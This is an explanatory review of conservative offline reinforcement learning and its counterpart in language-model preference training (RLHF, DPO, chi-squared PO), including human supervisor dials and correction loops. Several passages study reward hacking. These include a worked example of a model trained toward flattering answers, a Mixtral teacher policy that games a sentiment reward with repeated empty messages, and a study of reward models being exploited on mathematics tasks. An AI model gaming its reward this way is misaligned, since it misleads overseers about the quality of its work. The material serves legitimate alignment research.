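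Choosing a policy from the log and using the whole budget to train it scored 36.7. Testing all 16 policies and deploying the best one unchanged scored 78.5. The proposed method scored 85.0. It forecasts how far each policy will improve, trains the most promising one, and switches when another looks better. The first strategy did badly mainly because its starting policy was poor, but training sometimes made it worse. On one walker dataset, training lowered the chosen policy's score from 22.7 to 6.1, while the best candidate, left unchanged, scored 100.

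*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), a follow-up with more tasks and a larger budget, reports 82.3 for a similar method, compared with 64.3 for training one randomly chosen policy and 63.1 for training all the policies equally. The method did poorly on tasks where no policy improved early, because it could use the whole budget looking for one that did.

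### A dial for the supervisor

Each policy in a candidate set has a fixed constraint strength. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) instead make it an input that the supervisor can change while the policy runs. Their method, LION, takes the state and a setting λ between 0 and 1, and returns an action. A larger λ makes the policy less conservative, the opposite of its effect in CQL.

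LION first trains a copy of the behaviour policy and four models of the environment. It then trains the adjustable policy on simulated episodes in those models, maximising

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[\lambda\,e(s_t,a_t)-(1-\lambda)\,p(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t,\lambda)$$

where e is the lowest reward that any of the four models predicts and p is the squared distance between the policy's action and the copy's. At λ = 0 only the distance counts, so the policy imitates the recorded behaviour. At λ = 1 only the predicted reward counts. Some pessimism remains even there, because e is the lowest of four predictions. When Swazinna and colleagues used the average prediction instead, performance near λ = 1 fell more steeply on data from the two better controllers.

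Each simulated episode uses a randomly drawn λ, so one network learns the whole range. About three-quarters of the draws fall within 0.05 of either end. When the draws were spread evenly, the policy no longer reproduced the recorded behaviour accurately at λ = 0. Training also penalises departures from the logged actions at λ = 0. Without this penalty, the policy followed the copy of the recorded behaviour in simulated states but drifted away from the real data.

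Equal increases in λ don't produce equal changes in behaviour. In the earlier example of a logged green light, where each extra second adds one point of predicted reward, the formula adds λ/(2(1 − λ)) seconds, which is half a second at λ = 0.5, 4.5 seconds at 0.9, 9.5 at 0.95 and 49.5 at 0.99. A supervisor used to small changes over most of the range might be surprised by the much larger ones near λ = 1.

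In use, Swazinna and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Start at λ = 0 and check that the policy really does reproduce the familiar behaviour.
2. Increase λ by a small, constant amount and observe the result.
3. If the return falls, or the supervisor dislikes what the policy does, go back to the last satisfactory setting.

The supervisor can stop for any reason, including one that nobody wrote into the reward. Supervisors with different tastes can also run the same policy at different settings, so the team doesn't have to retrain it for each one.

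### Results with the dial

Swazinna and colleagues tested LION on a simulated industrial plant with delayed effects, noise and hidden variables. They recorded 16 datasets from a bad, a mediocre and an optimised controller, with different amounts of random action mixed in. At its best setting, LION matched or beat the best competing method on 13 datasets and came close on the other three. The comparison somewhat favours LION, because its best setting was chosen after all its settings had been measured, while the competitors ran only at their standard settings.

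How the results change across settings matters more for a supervisor. As λ increased, the return usually rose to a single peak and then fell, while the distance from the recorded behaviour grew steadily. Policies trained separately with MOPO at neighbouring settings often behaved very differently.

A cautious supervisor depends on that smoothness. Swazinna and colleagues calculated where someone would end up by moving in small steps and stopping at the first fall in return. They compared LION with MOPO and with RvS, which trains a policy to aim for whatever return the user requests. Returns on this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

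| Data | LION's final λ | LION's return | MOPO's return | RvS's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad controller, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre controller, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 | −86.6 |
| Optimised controller, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 | −61.9 |

On two of these datasets, MOPO's search ended only one step from its starting point. With LION, the supervisor could turn the dial all the way up on data from the bad controller, but had to stop early on the other two datasets. In steps of 0.05, LION's search takes 21 settings on the bad controller's data, and 6 and 9 on the other two.

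The table covers only three of the 16 datasets. The rule also relies on accurate measurements. If each step had a 5 per cent chance of showing a false drop, a search that should go from 0 to 1 in 20 steps would stop too soon 64 per cent of the time. Running more episodes at each setting would make false drops less likely but lengthen the search.

The method has other limits. Predictions from the environment models become less accurate over long episodes, and methods with Q-values usually handle delayed rewards better. When Swazinna and colleagues tried to add the same dial to TD3+BC, the policy behaved identically at every setting. Copying may also fail if several operators with different habits produced the log. Starting with the familiar behaviour at λ = 0 is safe only if that behaviour was already safe. No people took part in these experiments, so it is unclear how well a supervisor would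 use the dial.

### Loosening the constraint automatically

Someone who looks after many machines can't adjust each one's trade-off setting by hand. *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023) compares seven automatic searches on 19 datasets. Stopping at the first fall in return was safe but gave the lowest final returns. A more relaxed rule continues until the return drops below that of the original controller, then goes back to the best setting found so far. Its average shortfall against the original controller during the search was still close to zero, and its final returns were nearly as good as those of the best searches. General-purpose optimisers found good settings faster but tried more bad ones on the way. When only a few tests were possible, the relaxed rule did much worse because it moves in small steps.

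The same idea works with separately trained policies if the team arranges them from strictest to loosest. Applied to the twenty policies of Li and colleagues, the simple rule of stopping at the first fall in score gives:

| Task | Scores in order of testing, strictest first | Policy kept | Best score available |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.76, 0.90, 0.92, 0.90 | λ = 5 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.64, 0.65, 0.77, 0.72 | λ = 5 | 0.77 |
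| Walker2d | 0.56, 0.64, 0.24 | λ = 10 (0.64) | 0.70 |
| Traffic light | 0.79, 0.78 | λ = 100 | 0.79 |

The rule finds the best policy on three tasks and scores 0.06 below the best policy on the fourth. It never deploys the unconstrained policy, which the bandit deploys on all four. Each score is an average over 20 episodes, so the search would take between 40 and 80 episodes per task, fewer than the 100 that the bandit needed.

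It was partly luck that the search stopped at λ = 1 on HalfCheetah and Hopper, because one more improvement would have led it to the unconstrained policy (λ = 0). The team can prevent that by leaving λ = 0 out of the sequence. On Walker2d, the poor result at λ = 5 ended the search before it reached the better policy at λ = 1, which shows a weakness of training the policies separately.

### Retraining on the supervisor's corrections

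If every policy in the set has faults, choosing among them won't remove the faults. Li and colleagues therefore also let the supervisor correct a policy while it runs:

1. At each step, the policy proposes an action.
2. If the action differs from the supervisor's by more than the tolerance, the supervisor's action goes ahead instead, and the system logs the override.
3. After the episode, the team retrains the policy on the logged overrides and starts again.

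The overrides show what the supervisor would do in states that the policy itself reaches. According to the bounds that Levine and colleagues describe, this kind of information slows the growth of mistakes.

For continuous actions, retraining first updates the Q-values with the usual Bellman error. It then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D^{o}}\Big[Q(s,\pi(s))-\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2\Big]$$

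where 𝒟ᵒ is the set of overrides and a is the supervisor's action. This is the TD3+BC objective with the supervisor's corrections in place of the old log. The policy still pursues predicted reward, but the penalty now pulls it towards the person watching.

For discrete actions, the policy simply picks the highest Q-value, so the correction has to change the Q-values themselves. Li and colleagues add this term to the Bellman error:

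$$\max_{a'}\big[Q(s,a')+\ell(a,a')\big]-Q(s,a)$$

Here ℓ is zero if a′ is the supervisor's action and 1 otherwise. Suppose the operator overrides a phase with a Q-value of 8.0 and chooses one with a Q-value of 7.5. The term equals 8.0 + 1 − 7.5 = 1.5. It falls to zero only when the Q-value of the operator's phase is at least 1 higher than that of every other phase, so the policy is then likely to choose that phase without an override.

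After up to 200 episodes on the robots and 100 on the traffic light, the results were:

| Task | Return before / after | Disagreements before / after | Fall in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,362 / 7,353 | 93 / 67 | 28% |
| Hopper | 3,368 / 3,374 | 264 / 81 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 3,787 / 3,843 | 253 / 118 | 53% |
| Traffic light | 906 / 928 | 457 / 147 | 68% |

Disagreements decreased on every task, and return stayed about the same or rose slightly. The supervisors had learned from the same reward as the policies, so agreeing with them was unlikely to lower the return much. A supervisor who cared about something the reward omits might have lowered the return. Li and colleagues don't say whether the supervisor was still overriding actions during the final episodes. If so, part of the return came from the supervisor's actions.

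### Which policies the corrections repaired

Li and colleagues write that they chose the worst policy on each task for this experiment, but the starting figures don't match those of the unconstrained policies, which had the lowest scores. On HalfCheetah they resemble those of the strictest policy, λ = 100, and on the traffic light task they are identical to those at λ = 5, each the worst penalised policy on its task. On Hopper and Walker2d, the starting figures don't exactly match any of the five published policies, but they are far better than those of the unconstrained ones.

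The experiment therefore shows that corrections can improve a policy that already works fairly well. It doesn't show that they can repair a reward-pursuing policy that behaves dangerously, which is where a team would most want help.

A human supervisor would struggle to correct the unconstrained policies. On HalfCheetah, the program standing in for the supervisor disagreed with more than half of the actions. A person who had to override the policy that often would effectively be doing the job by hand. The team would do better to start with a constrained policy and correct its remaining faults.

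Human corrections would also be less regular than the program's. The program compared every action with its own and caught every disagreement. In the robot-arm experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people mostly stepped in when progress had stalled, so the action they interrupted was not necessarily the mistake. Retraining on such an override may teach the policy to avoid a harmless action without correcting the earlier error. If two operators with different habits take turns, the squared penalty pulls the policy towards the average of their corrections, as it does with recorded actions.

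Retraining can also damage behaviour that nobody complained about. The records contain only the steps at which the supervisor objected, and nothing in the formulas above keeps the policy unchanged in other states. Before each round of retraining, the team should save the current policy and keep a set of ordinary situations in which the supervisor was content. If the retrained policy does worse in those situations, the team can restore the saved one.

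## The same choice in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give responses that people prefer. The second stage often uses a fixed set of human comparisons, so, as in other offline learning, training can favour responses that nobody has judged. The standard safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its state before this stage. In published tests, a very weak penalty has ruined models, while a strong one can keep a model close to mediocre examples.

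### Human comparisons as recorded data

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The behaviour policy is the *reference model*, usually one that developers have trained to imitate good answers. It writes two responses to each prompt, a person picks the better one, and the log stores the pair. Each episode has only one action, so errors can't build up through the Bellman equation as they do in control tasks, but training can still favour responses with overestimated values.

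The classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model r̂ to the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. It then trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured here in units called nats. A larger β is stricter for every method in this section. The policy writes new responses during this training, but the reward model scores them and no person sees them. Its score for an unusual response is as much a guess as the Q-value of an out-of-data action.

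The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the weighted-imitation formula from the control tasks, with β as the temperature. Suppose the reference model gives an accurate answer 20 per cent of the time and a flattering one 10 per cent, and the reward model wrongly scores the flattering answer one point higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives the flattering answer about 1.4 times as often as the accurate one, and with β = 0.1 it does so about 11,000 times as often.

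*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. As in weighted imitation, a response with zero prior probability would stay impossible. But language models give almost every string some small probability, so this safeguard rarely rules anything out.

### Direct preference optimisation

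Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the comparisons by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

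Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). DPO trains only on the recorded pairs and generates no new responses, so it is strictly offline.

If 80 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, DPO fits their choices exactly when the odds of A against B have grown by a factor of 4^{1/β}. This factor is 4 when β = 1 and about a million when β = 0.1. Most pairs appear in the data only once, so the winner has won every recorded comparison, and the loss keeps falling however far the odds grow. A variant called IPO trains the model toward a fixed margin between the two responses. Another, SLiC, stops widening the margin once it is large enough.

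### What weak constraints do

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the second model and tracked the policy's gold-standard score. Beyond some point, further optimisation can lower that score, which is called *overoptimisation*.

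DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven constraint strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the constraint weakened, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest models overoptimised almost immediately, while larger models and those trained with IPO were less prone to it.

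The earlier work on reward models had described the gain in true reward by a formula, which Rafailov and colleagues also fitted to their win rates:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Under this formula, the gain falls to zero when the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

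The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the recorded responses, so it doesn't constrain their total probability. Suppose two judges disagree about responses A and B, and response C never appears in the data. A model that splits its probability equally between A and B has the same loss as one that almost always writes C. Rafailov and colleagues used three methods to train a small network on an artificial task with a single recorded comparison. Under all three, sequences outside the data gained substantial probability while the recorded ones lost it.

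Developers can't easily detect the problem from training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate was only weakly related to its loss or to how accurately it ranked recorded pairs. As with the robot policies, developers have to examine what the model does.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, tested weaker constraints on the same summarisation task. They compared DPO with their own method, χPO, which adds a stricter penalty. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline, averaged over three training runs:

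| Constraint strength β (larger is stricter) | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

With β = 0.005 and four passes, the judge rejected almost every summary from DPO. This fits Li and colleagues' claim about reward-pursuing policies, although the judge was again a program. The model also had only about a billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would degrade less.

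### What strong constraints cost

The rising part of Rafailov and colleagues' curve shows that loosening a strict constraint at first produced better summaries. The reward implied by a DPO model also followed response length more closely under a stricter constraint. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model that is tightly constrained, or has little capacity, relies on simple features such as length.

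*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026) argues that DPO's constraint is too conservative for training a model to answer hotel reviews. The log held one manager reply per review, and some of those replies were poor. A model that has to stay close to their general pattern will inherit some of their faults.

They propose a *support constraint*, which allows any response that the data make reasonably plausible, even if uncommon. In the earlier log of 97 cautious actions and three bold ones, raising the share of bold actions from 3 to 90 per cent incurs a divergence penalty of 2.8 nats. A support constraint could allow the same change without a penalty, because the bold action is in the data. Only the estimated reward would then distinguish a good rare response from a lucky one.

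Wang and Ge's complete method scored 17.0 per cent higher than the best competitor on one automatic measure and won 71.8 per cent of overall human comparisons. However, it also adds missing facts to the training data, constructs pairs of better and worse replies, and presents the easier pairs first. The results therefore support the method as a whole and don't measure how much the divergence penalty had been lowering performance.

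### Rare but extreme reward errors

Even a strict divergence penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. If the error has a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

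Suppose a policy copies the reference model almost all the time but occasionally gives a response with a measured reward above some threshold t. The table compares a heavy-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model, with a light-tailed one, which exceeds it with probability e^{−t}:

| Reward distribution | Threshold t | New share of responses above t | Gain in average measured reward | Divergence, in nats |
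|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can get the same gain for almost no divergence by choosing responses that are more extreme, but choosing them less often. If those responses score highly only because of errors, true quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence.

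They also prove that loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and if true quality and the error are independent and both light-tailed.

The rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text also found no way to exploit the larger reward model while staying close to the original language model. Using the best text it found in 1 per cent of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer errors.

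A bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, but cutting off extreme values can create a new error. A stock-trading program, for example, would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. But light tails alone don't make a reward model safe. Kwa and colleagues think overoptimisation still occurs because a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response, and the responses it overrates are often bad.

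### Staying close to an imitator

The reference model only approximates the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can therefore stay close to the reference model and still do things those people would never do. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the reference model gives it a 1 per cent chance because it has too little data to rule the action out. A policy that matches the reference model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

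Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's recorded actions and gives shorter programs more weight. For each such program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event not in the record happens, then maximises the reward, so both fit the record equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. A policy can then switch to maximising reward and incur a total penalty of at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, over its whole lifetime. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

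Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a policy built on the same model played a teacher. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers fixed the total divergence allowed in each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, so a rapid exchange of empty messages earned a steady reward. Most of the divergence from the reference model came at the start, because once a conversation contains several silences, the reference model also predicts more. With 10 nats, the policy did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat policy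 and 85 per cent with the 10-nat policy.

A divergence of 10 nats allows a policy to settle on behaviour that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers answer with repeated silence even that often. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

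The experiment is limited because Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward. It therefore supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviours to which the imitator assigns some probability, but not the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put an action at 10, 4 and 0 per cent, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the policy asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at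 a practical scale. It also needs an available supervisor, although requests for help should become rarer over time.

They don't recommend replacing the divergence with a simpler measure of distance, such as total variation, which adds up the differences in probability. Under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfect. A divergence penalty at least rules out anything the reference policy would never do.

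### The chi-squared alternative

Huang and colleagues argue that the usual divergence penalty penalizes a model too little for making rare responses common. χPO adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of the ratio π/π_ref instead of the average of its logarithm. In the DPO loss, this means replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref, and limiting extreme values.

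If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, training with the usual penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. With the added penalty, the limit is about 11 times, ignoring constant factors.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. With their parameter n set to 100, the reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.5 per cent each. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the data, and the reward model happens to confuse them. The fourth response is worth 0. Solving their formulas gives these results:

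| Policy | Safe response | Wrongly favoured response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| Usual penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Usual penalty, β = 0.22 (about the best for it) | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| With chi-squared penalty, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

At β = 0.1, the usual penalty makes the policy worse than the reference model. A stricter setting avoids this but also keeps more of the worthless fourth response.

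Huang and colleagues prove that χPO, with a suitable β, can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. The best β also depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues also show that no method can achieve the same guarantee if preferences can be circular, as pooled judgements sometimes are.

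In the summarisation tests, χPO's main advantage was robustness. Its best win rate was 56.5 per cent, against 55.8 for DPO, a difference well within the variation between runs. But χPO stayed near 50 per cent at the weak regularisation setting where DPO collapsed. Some of this robustness is a matter of scale, because χPO holds the model closer to the reference than DPO does at the same β.

The chi-squared penalty would also prevent reward gains at little penalty in the heavy-tailed example, where the first change would incur a penalty of about 100,000 units before multiplying by β. This protection requires the reward to have finite variance. The penalty doesn't resolve Cohen and colleagues' objection, because it still measures distance from the imitator.

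### Can a conservative start make later training worse?

Developers often follow offline training with further training on new responses. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conservative first stage is an unsafe start to this process, even though it keeps the model near text that the reward model can score reliably.

They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, with DPO at three constraint strengths. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score from three smaller reward models. To detect reward hacking, meaning a rising score without better answers, they measured how many answers were correct. They divided the score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and summed the positive differences over training. This total, the damage, was 31.1 with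 β = 0.31, 43.0 with β = 1.00 and 145.8 with β = 2.38.

According to Sahoo and colleagues, this happens because strict training makes the model's responses more uniform, the reward models' scores for those responses diverge more, and further training exploits the divergence.

The evidence for this is weak. Three unrelated numbers are in increasing order one time in six, so the ordering can't support the reported significance below 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues give one damage figure per setting and don't estimate how much it would vary between runs. Their recommended limit of β = 1.08 comes from a curve with three adjustable constants. Such a curve will pass through almost any three increasing points, so the perfect fit proves little, as they acknowledge.

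The results also can't separate the effect of a conservative start from the effect of the later penalty, because the penalty in the second stage was proportional to the β from the first. At equal divergence, the strictest model's penalty was nearly eight times the loosest model's. A stronger penalty should normally limit reward hacking, but it could also slow the improvement in accuracy, which would widen the measured gap.

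The measurements don't fit the explanation well either. Entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings after DPO. During further training it rose slightly in the strictest model, though it should have fallen if the explanation were right. One reason may be that all three settings were strict. Even the loosest used a β about six times the 0.05 that Huang and colleagues call standard for DPO, so the experiment doesn't compare cautious training with bold training.

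Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy can't rise as β increases, but the result of their derivation is that it can't fall. The derivation also leaves out the reference model's probabilities. With those included, entropy can rise or fall.

The damage measure may be the most serious problem. For the loosest model, the gap at one point reached about minus three million, probably because this model got no answers right in its starting batch, so the calculation divided later accuracy by a tiny constant. If so, any later batch with a correct answer would produce a huge negative gap, which the damage total counts as zero. That alone could explain why the loosest model seems to have the least damage.

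Sahoo and colleagues also interpret the mostly negative gaps as a sign that the reward models overestimated performance. They define a negative gap as one where accuracy grew more than the score did, relative to where each began.

The idea is plausible, since the most optimistic policy adapted best when the task changed in the earlier robot experiments. A proper test for language models would vary the offline constraint and the later penalty independently, and include the weak settings that developers commonly use. With five offline settings, a perfectly increasing order would arise by chance only once in 120 times. Each combination would need several training runs, and researchers should report the reward score and the accuracy on a fixed set of problems separately, without dividing by starting values. To test the explanation, they could change the variety of a model's responses directly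 without changing its starting accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues also call for trials with more constraint strengths, other models and other tasks.
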